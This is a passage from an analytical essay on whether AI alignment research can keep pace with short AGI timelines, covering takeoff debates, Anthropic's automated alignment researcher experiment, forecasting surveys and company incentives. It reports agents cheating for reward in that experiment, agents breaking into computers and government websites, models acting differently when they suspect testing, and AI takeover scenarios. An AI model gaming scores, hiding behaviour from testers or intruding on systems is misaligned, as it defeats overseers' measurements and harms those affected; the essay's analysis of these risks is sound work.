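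Companies do not always give in to this pressure. After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It did so even though Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

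Each of these pauses followed a failure, and the only one with a stated length lasted two weeks. The pauses gave OpenAI time to repair its systems and extend its monitoring. The Superalignment team was supposed to have four years, until July 2027, for its more difficult task.

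## The case that alignment research can keep pace

Few people who think alignment research can keep up claim the problem is easy. Some expect AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to learn from each generation. Others expect AI to do much of the alignment research, or think the outcome depends mainly on how carefully companies work.

### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, set out the case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

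In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) argues that before anyone builds AGI, somebody will have built a slightly worse system that has already transformed the world. His reasons are that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as much impact. He thought history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

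The best counterargument to a gradual takeoff that Christiano knew of was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If the last system before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and AGI would arrive abruptly. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every system as useful as they can. He answered the argument from recursive self-improvement similarly, saying that a worse AGI would also improve itself, only more slowly.

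If he is right, researchers will meet most alignment problems first in systems that people can still correct. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expects this. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he accepted some risk when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, because its earlier good behaviour may not continue. But he thought researchers could already make progress on the underlying problems, such as overseeing superhuman systems and understanding what happens inside them.

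Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with him. But he sees no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman, a transition he thinks could come within two to three years.

The term "slow takeoff" can also mislead. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls its economic threshold arbitrary and warns that people easily bring in other assumptions with it, such as that alignment will be much easier. Gradual progress guarantees a series of weaker systems to study, but researchers may not have long with each one.

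### Why waiting might make takeoff faster

Altman gave another reason not to wait in 2023, when he claimed that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of his essay, quotes his argument that short timelines might make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave a smaller compute overhang, or stock of unused chips. A slower takeoff would then give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

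Suppose a company works out how to build AGI today, but the available chips can run only 1,000 copies of it, so the company has to wait for more chips to run more. Now suppose instead that everyone stops AI research for five years while the supply of chips doubles every year. When research resumes and somebody makes the same discovery, there are enough chips for 32,000 copies. The delay gave people five more years before AGI but took away much of the time they would have had to adjust after it arrived. Altman's argument therefore holds only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, which is plausible if most useful safety work requires studying very capable systems.

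One reader pointed out that the overhang depends on why AGI arrives late. If it takes ten years because the research is hard, companies will use new chips as they become available, and no extra stock will build up. The overhang grows when research stops but chip production continues, so slowing both would avoid much of it. The same reader thought very short timelines could mean a larger overhang, because companies would not yet have scaled up as far as they could.

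Others doubted that the argument explained OpenAI's conduct. Altman was trying to raise money to manufacture more AI chips, and one commenter thought that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination harder. These are reasons to distrust the strategy, but they don't settle whether a later takeoff would be faster.

### What Christiano expects now

By November 2026, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and his forecasts had become much more alarming. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview he gave as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers move as fast as they can.

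Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible.

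Mathematics was one reason for the change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. In his second lecture he argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, adds that Christiano considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power. But machine learning also attracts far more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal for the companies.

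His main short-term worry is a feedback loop. He says AI companies are increasingly automating their own development, which could rapidly raise both the amount and the quality of the labour going into it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Part of what he argued in 2018 is consistent with these forecasts. Weaker systems did come first, and they are already useful. But he now thinks the remaining steps may follow one another very quickly. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon doubled the world economy in a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, because the economy would not first have doubled over a four-year period. Progress can go through every intermediate step and still leave researchers only a few months with each generation of systems.

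Christiano thinks companies can get through the next few generations of models by building better graders and stopping models from cheating for reward. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The overall odds could still be better, since two independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one works. But approaches that depend on the same graders or the same ability to read a model's reasoning may well fail together.

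The best-known gradualist now hopes that AI systems will solve the alignment problem during the intelligence explosion itself. Before anyone has to depend on that, he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, somebody might steal its methods and race ahead.

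### Having AI do the research

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the classic case for this approach. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he thought it was likely to work, partly because evaluating something, including alignment research, is often easier than producing it.

If a person can check a piece of research in a tenth of the time it would take to do it, one researcher can supervise ten times as much work as they could do alone. To go beyond that, people need AI to help with the checking, and they have to be able to trust that help too.

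The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more conditional case. He describes one feedback loop that makes AI more capable and another that uses AI to make the world safer, through alignment research, monitoring and better security. He sees the best opportunity in the period when AI can do a great deal of safety work but is still too weak to overpower its supervisors. A fast takeoff shortens this period, so the plan may depend on slowing AI development to prolong it. Carlsmith also distinguishes experimental alignment research from conceptual work, such as judging whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. He thinks the experimental work is easier to automate, and that its results can make it safer to hand the conceptual work to AI.

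Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level AI alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher. Alignment draws on general skills and knowledge, so nobody can build an AI that is good only at alignment research. A company with such a system could use it to make AI safer, but could use it equally well to build the next model.

### Nine AI agents and one alignment problem

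Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open alignment problem. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI smarter than they are.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Let *W* be the weak teacher's accuracy, *C* the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers, and *S* its accuracy after learning from the weak teacher. The score is the share of the gap that the method recovers:

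(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 75%, for example, the score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The experimenters then set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents thought of ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

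Some of the successful ideas were simple. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that scored 0.68 by training the strong model first on the examples the teacher is most confident about and then on all of them. A stranger method scored 0.75 by selecting the half of the examples where the teacher's answers best fit patterns already in the strong model. Several directions that the researchers had expected to fail worked.

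Without the suggested starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. The comparison is also somewhat tilted in the agents' favor, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. However, much of the reason for using AI is that its hours are cheap.

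How well the methods carried over to other tasks was mixed:

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Made performance worse |

The best method's 0.47 on coding was still double the human baseline. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so it was not the one that reached 0.97. On Sonnet 4 it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

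A second project tackled problems closer to those of real products. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes having Claude train models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. For deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also reduced deception in a model 4.5 times as large. This is better evidence than the first experiment that AI can help make models behave well, though the agents again had a score to improve.

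### Results that are hard to check

The agents in the April experiment also cheated. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to find a way to learn from the teacher's judgements, but instead ran pieces of code to see whether they worked. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. They found that limiting how often agents could submit answers for scoring stopped such cheating only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

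Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems do not. It describes alignment research as often "fuzzier" than capabilities research. If that is right, the same AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because an agent can make faster progress when it gets a reliable score after every attempt.

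This difference is a matter of degree. Capabilities research also involves fuzzy judgments, such as which large training run to attempt, and some safety problems have clear measures. But a capabilities researcher can often tell that a model has improved by watching it solve harder problems, while an alignment researcher who sees a model behave well still has to work out whether it would behave well in untested situations.

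Wen and colleagues think the main shortage in alignment research is shifting from people who can come up with ideas and carry them out to good ways of evaluating the results. They hope better weak-to-strong methods will help with evaluation by letting people train agents to judge fuzzier work. But the experimenters could score the agents because they had the correct answers and hid them. Nobody has the answers for research that people cannot judge, so people would have to trust that a method still works where they can no longer measure it.

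Anthropic also warns of an "alien science", in which AI produces ideas that people can no longer verify. Leike's principle that checking work is easier than producing it may hold for most alignment research but fail for the few results that a decision to build superintelligence depends on.

### When both kinds of research speed up

Even if AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment's lead shrinks. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take five more years of research and superintelligence would take six. If AI makes both kinds of research eight times as fast, alignment takes seven and a half months and superintelligence takes nine. Alignment still comes first, but by about six weeks instead of a year. That is less than the 54 days it took OpenAI to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

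The order changes when the two speed up by different amounts, or when some of the alignment work cannot speed up at all:

| Alignment work left, at today's pace | What AI does to the pace of research | Superintelligence arrives after | Alignment is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Nothing | 72 months | 60 months |
| 5 years | Both 8 times as fast | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| 5 years | Capabilities 8 times, alignment 4 times | 9 months | 15 months |
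| 5 years | Both 8 times, except for one year of alignment work that still takes a year | 9 months | 18 months |
| 8 years | Both 8 times as fast | 9 months | 12 months |
| 8 years | As above, but with four times as much AI labour on alignment | 9.5 months | 7.9 months |

The fourth row shows the effect of steps that must happen in order, if faster thinking cannot shorten them. In the last row, a company raises alignment's share of its AI labour from 5% to 20%. If Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for parallel researchers also holds for alignment, quadrupling the number of researchers speeds up alignment research by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. Capabilities research slows by only about 5%, because the researchers it loses were adding little. A modest shift in how a company divides its AI labour could therefore change whether alignment or capabilities research finishes first.

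Adding labour also has limits. On the same assumption, moving every AI researcher to alignment would make alignment research only about 2.5 times as fast as it was with 5% of them. The company would also have to keep to its plan when capabilities research looked more profitable, and OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team is a poor precedent. Altman wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase, and speeding up both equally would not increase it.

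### How much depends on care

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

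On this view, more capable models are also more useful to study. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Researchers can now study deception in systems that write out their reasoning and carry out long tasks, which was impossible a decade ago.

There are some signs that alignment research is paying off. OpenAI's Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, though the company then shelved the next version. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". The researcher even found it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would, but doesn't think this settles the problem for stronger systems.

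The improvement is hard to measure because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. For example, a model might break its rules in 30% of the tasks it believes are real but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nothing, testers will record violations in 30% of tests. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 90% of the tests, they will record violations in 3%. The recorded rate would fall tenfold even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

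A model may notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so suspicion alone does not show that it behaves differently when tested. Researchers can look for a difference by making tests more realistic, comparing cases where the model does and doesn't voice suspicion, and checking its behaviour in real use. But the comparison fails if the model hides its suspicion, and most real use gives it no chance to do anything catastrophic.

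How much the good behaviour of current models matters was also one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in a debate described in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Current AIs mostly seem nice, but they do not yet greatly outnumber people or exceed them in ability. Testing them while they are weaker can only partly show whether their good behaviour would generalise to a situation where they did.

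Amodei himself does not expect care to be enough if AI development continues at full speed. He considers this the most dangerous period and wants the industry to slow down enough to get through it safely, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. The two disagree about how hard alignment is, but both want more time than the fastest forecasts allow.

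## The case that the timelines are too short

If the fastest forecasts turned out to be wrong, alignment researchers would have more time even if no one slowed AI development. Many sceptics now accept that AI is automating parts of AI research, but they doubt that this will soon produce AI that is better than people at everything else, or that the world would change as quickly as the AI did.

### From AI research to other work

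Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions one step in Lifland and colleagues' forecast. Their model treats the move from a SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign that AI is speeding up AI research counts as a sign that superintelligence is near. People with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect progress to depend on things outside AI companies, such as collecting data about other kinds of work. METR's report on Anthropic, which prompted the new forecast, concerns only the automation of AI research, so it gives people who already expected AI to plateau before superintelligence no reason to change their minds.

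AI research is unusually well suited to automation by AI. A researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the model's score rises. An AI company owns the computers, has records of its earlier experiments and can test many variations at once. By contrast, a hospital manager who reorganises a ward may wait a year to see whether the change helped, cannot rerun that year with the old arrangement, and has probably never written down most of what they know about the staff.

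How long an AI takes to master a job depends heavily on how long it must wait for feedback. If the job takes eight rounds of trying something, waiting for the result and adjusting, the AI can finish in a working day when each round lasts an hour, but needs eight years when each lasts a year. Thinking 30 times as fast would hardly shorten those eight years, because the AI would spend nearly all of them waiting. Putting copies to work in a thousand hospitals would teach the AI more in each round and might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take a year.

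Events in 2025 give this argument some support. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training models on easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and coding, would also make them better at messier work. Timelines lengthened that year as the enthusiasm wore off.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that learning methods carry over even when particular skills do not. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models later proved useful in many other fields. On this view, a SAR only has to find a better way of learning, which its successors can then apply to hospital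 management.

Patel also disputes that better data has to come from experts in each field. He and a Princeton student compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more cleverly and having AI generate more of it, both of which AI researchers can do without knowing much about other subjects. But the study used public collections of text, which don't contain the hospital manager's unwritten knowledge.

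Another objection, from Cindy Wu's reply to Patel, is that raising a score is useful only if it measures the right thing. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into scores that an AI can't cheat. Patel suggests measures of general ability that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests, but both have a score or a right answer, which much of hospital management lacks. In Anthropic's April experiment, some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem, which also supports Wu's objection.

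In a reply to an earlier essay by Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different reason to expect a short gap. People learn jobs from far fewer examples than AI needs and, as Davidson and Houlden also noted, with thousands of times less computation. If someone found a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs, without using more computation per example, existing chips could produce vastly superhuman AI. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before anyone found such a method, so finding it could be one of the first things a SAR does.

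Nobody has measured how well skill at AI research carries over to other work, so the size of the gap is mostly a guess. Lifland and colleagues' faster cases allow roughly six months, which looks short for a step that may require a new way of learning. But eight years may be far too long if a superhuman AI researcher finds one quickly. Tadepalli considers the obstacle plausible but takes no firm position on it, and thinks AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by less than the forecasters assume.

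### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Barfield reported in *Startups and academics clash* (2025). LeCun has long argued that human-level AI needs a model of how the physical world behaves, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

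A report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) includes a related argument. Text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. An agent that only reads or watches also can't learn how to act, because it can't test its beliefs about cause and effect.

LeCun objects to relying on scaling alone, but companies have also trained models to reason step by step and use tools. He could therefore be right about scaling even if AGI arrives soon. AI research also takes place almost entirely on computers, so a language model that knew little about the physical world might still do that research well enough to discover whatever language models are missing.

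Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can come up with new questions and theories is harder to answer in this way because it concerns research itself. An AI with this weakness might run excellent experiments in directions that people had chosen but be unable to choose a promising direction itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), sees the same limit in mathematics, where he finds very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

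Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. A new concept can be worth more to mathematicians than a long list of solved problems, because they want to understand. AI companies want models that are smarter or cheaper to train, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. Patel's example is again the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of its central mechanism, "attention". An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might have invented it sooner.

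This example benefits from hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other combinations to try and no sure way to tell which deserved an expensive test. Patel (2025) had himself drawn the opposite lesson from a similar case. The training procedure behind reasoning models looks simple in retrospect, but by his account it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, the first such model. At the time, he thought this showed how long even simple ideas take to get working. AI could have shortened the delay considerably if most of it was spent debugging, but much less if the hard part was deciding what to try.

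### Two surveys and what they asked

Many AI researchers share LeCun's doubt. In the AAAI's survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That percentage is probably based on only some of the 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over half answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

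The sample was 67% academics and 19% corporate researchers, and about a fifth of respondents were students. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies using them. If so, a mostly academic sample will overrepresent doubters, and a survey of company staff will overrepresent optimists.

The scaling question also included no date, so a respondent who expected a new approach to produce AGI in 2028 could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100.

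The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates from a survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked about a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

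The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that condition, the experts' dates would be later:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

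The last column is the middle column multiplied by 80%. The result is approximate because the figures are medians from separate questions. By this calculation, the experts' probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Other parts of the wording also make the date later. An AI could be better than every living scientist and programmer and still not count if it was a mediocre psychotherapist or if the company that had it kept it for internal use. A footnote in the institute's post gives a second definition, which requires AI to beat top human performance, but only on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

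The question is also easy to misread because it asks what other panellists will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute itself made an error over an earlier question of this kind and revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Even small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which AI experts' median date for automating all human jobs was 2116. The same survey's median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A job is largely a collection of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer.

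The panel was less conservative about programming. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. So both groups put about 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do every desk job well. The institute didn't ask them about a SAR here, but their answers are consistent with a long gap between AI that excels at technical research and TED-AI.

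### Sceptics whom events overtook

Sceptical forecasts about AI in mathematics and programming have done badly. In a 2022 tournament that Williams describes, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Experts also expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem much later than it did, with Navier–Stokes. Two months after that solution, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

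The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard coding problems in 2026. AI outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts for such benchmarks.

These failures are a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will be slow to master checkable work, and so to take an early SAR seriously. But the argument about the gap between a SAR and TED-AI predicts fast progress in fields where work can be checked, so AI's results in mathematics are only weak evidence against it.

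Williams argues more generally that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in human history needs unusually good evidence. He admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive.

Ege Erdil's forecasts are one example of this position. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam by the end of 2027 and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

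In June 2025, Patel argued that language models could not do most white-collar jobs because they did not learn from experience as people do. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028 and learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

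By November 2026 he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. One reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. He also cites METR's report and the companies' own accounts of using AI for research.

Patel still doesn't think AI can learn on the job. He says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor and that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but he has changed his mind about how much this matters. In 2025, a forecaster who had worked on AI 2027 told him that AI would first become superhuman at coding and then automate AI research, after which an advance that seemed likely in 2032 might arrive within the same year. Patel now accepts a version of this argument. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as AI made in the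 roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The strength of this argument depends on whether AI research resembles solving mathematical problems. An AI can attempt another proof mainly by thinking for longer, whereas many AI experiments need scarce chips. Informed people have also moved in the other direction. Tadepalli, for example, had largely confirmed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them later in November.

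One of Patel's arguments in 2025 was that AGI would probably come either this decade or much later, with a lower chance in each year after 2030, because growth in computing power would slow. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and argued that limits on chips, electricity and spending would end this around 2030. At fourfold a year, training runs become 1,000 times as large in five years. At 40% a year, the same increase would take about 20 years. An AI that speeds up research on algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth.

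### Capability, products and adoption

Political scientists and economists ask when AI will transform society, which could happen late even if the capability arrives early. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call such technologies normal even when they transform the world, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

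In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates this process into stages. New methods, such as language models, come first. Companies then turn them into products, such as AI code editors. Early adopters start using these, perhaps to make simple apps, and finally people and organisations adapt to what the technology makes possible. Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, gives a legal example. Building the next language model is an invention and using it in a better legal research tool is an innovation, but diffusion requires persuading many law firms to adopt the tool.

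The later stages are slower partly because products have to work reliably outside the laboratory. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that a diagnostic tool makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, it needs to test the tool on about 30,000 representative cases and find no serious mistakes. At 100 cases a day, that takes 300 days. A more intelligent tool may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital still needs those cases to confirm that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind capability, and institutions and regulation add to the delay. They also think benchmarks and exams are poor guides to economic effects because these tests measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of products.

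This is a good argument against expecting hospitals and law firms to change within months of a technical breakthrough. It is much less convincing about AI companies, and a feedback loop in AI research requires adoption at only a few of them. Their researchers can start using a model as soon as they build it, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the top tenth of its researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026.

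A general-purpose AI might also shorten some of the delays in its own adoption by designing products, training staff and helping regulators with their paperwork, but the hospital would still need its 30,000 cases.

The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are consistent with both views. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, the "technology of the century", and another 35% chance that it would matter more, on a scale comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans. On average, they had become slightly more likely to expect large effects since the summer of 2025.

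It is hard to say what would settle the dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their view and the superintelligence view are contradictory worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it. They were surprised when disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters, because one product should not change anyone's view of AI's long-term course. The same caution applies to people who changed their timelines after a single report in November 2026. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it is no better an argument than pointing out that company leaders profit from short timelines.

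### What a later date would mean for alignment

Only some of these delays help alignment researchers. If alignment needs five more years, but a SAR arrives in two and a half years and superintelligence a year later, alignment finishes 18 months late. If the step from a SAR to superintelligence takes four years instead, alignment finishes 18 months early. If superintelligence arrives on the original date but most of the economy takes 20 years to adopt it, alignment is still 18 months late.

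| What takes longer than the forecast | Does it give alignment researchers more time? |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can do AI research | Yes, unless the wait makes takeoff much faster |
| Getting from a SAR to TED-AI | Yes, if people can trust or contain the SAR |
| Turning AI into products and adopting them | No, unless AI needs wide adoption to become dangerous |

The condition on the SAR is hard to meet. If a misaligned SAR is already designing its successors, it may not matter much that they need four years to become good at hospital management. A narrow system can also do damage. The agents behind the July incident broke into computers, a skill that is easy to practise and check, without being better than people at most jobs.

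A long gap would also mean that AI is less useful for alignment. The reason to expect a long gap is that AI learns slowly where results are hard to check, and Anthropic describes much of alignment research as hard to check. A SAR could improve models quickly but be poor at judging whether they are safe. People would then have more years to work on alignment but less help from AI, which would be worst for plans that depend on automated alignment research.

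Slow adoption could delay the worst outcomes if an AI had to be given control of factories, power stations or weapons before it could take over. But it would not stop a misaligned AI inside a company from corrupting later systems that people do adopt. Slow adoption might also hide how close the danger was. If AI's effects on jobs and growth stayed small until after superintelligence existed, most voters and governments would see little reason to act before then.

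Mowshowitz thinks a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 but also have a fallback in case the crucial events come later. A company that drops slow, fundamental alignment research to prepare for 2027 could regret it if the gap between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) turns out to be five years.

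## The case that the timelines serve the companies' interests

Some critics distrust short timelines because the people who announce them would profit from being believed. These critics make five charges, each of which needs different evidence. They say short timelines raise money and share prices, attract staff and customers, and win rules that favour established companies. They also say talk of imminent superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does and helps justify a race with China.

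### What the companies stand to gain

The expected date of AGI affects what an AI company is worth today. Suppose investors expect a company to become hugely profitable once it has AGI. If they want a return of 15% a year, profits that start in three years are worth more than five times as much today as the same profits starting in 15 years (1.15^12 ≈ 5.35). A company leader who needs investors therefore has a reason to name an early date.

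In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) describes Altman as "desperate to demonstrate the potential of his models before he's out of cash". He was writing about the Navier–Stokes proof, and suspected OpenAI of taking credit from researchers who had been using its tools on the problem. Despite seeing this financial motive, Shultz called the proof a genuine breakthrough, and it made him waver in his usual scepticism about AI.

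*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a milder version of the charge against Anthropic. Karpf, who has analyzed tech executives' manifestos for years, was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that calls for slower progress in AI. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market, a figure that makes sense only if AI can do a large part of the world's paid work. Because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf thinks his concern about AI is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition.

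The timing of Amodei's statements is weak evidence on its own that they serve Anthropic's interests, because the company raises money so often that many of them were bound to come close to a fundraising round. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion. Amodei was also giving short timelines in 2023, long before the share offering. Forecasts that got shorter before each round and longer after it would be better evidence, but neither Karpf nor Shultz shows such a pattern.

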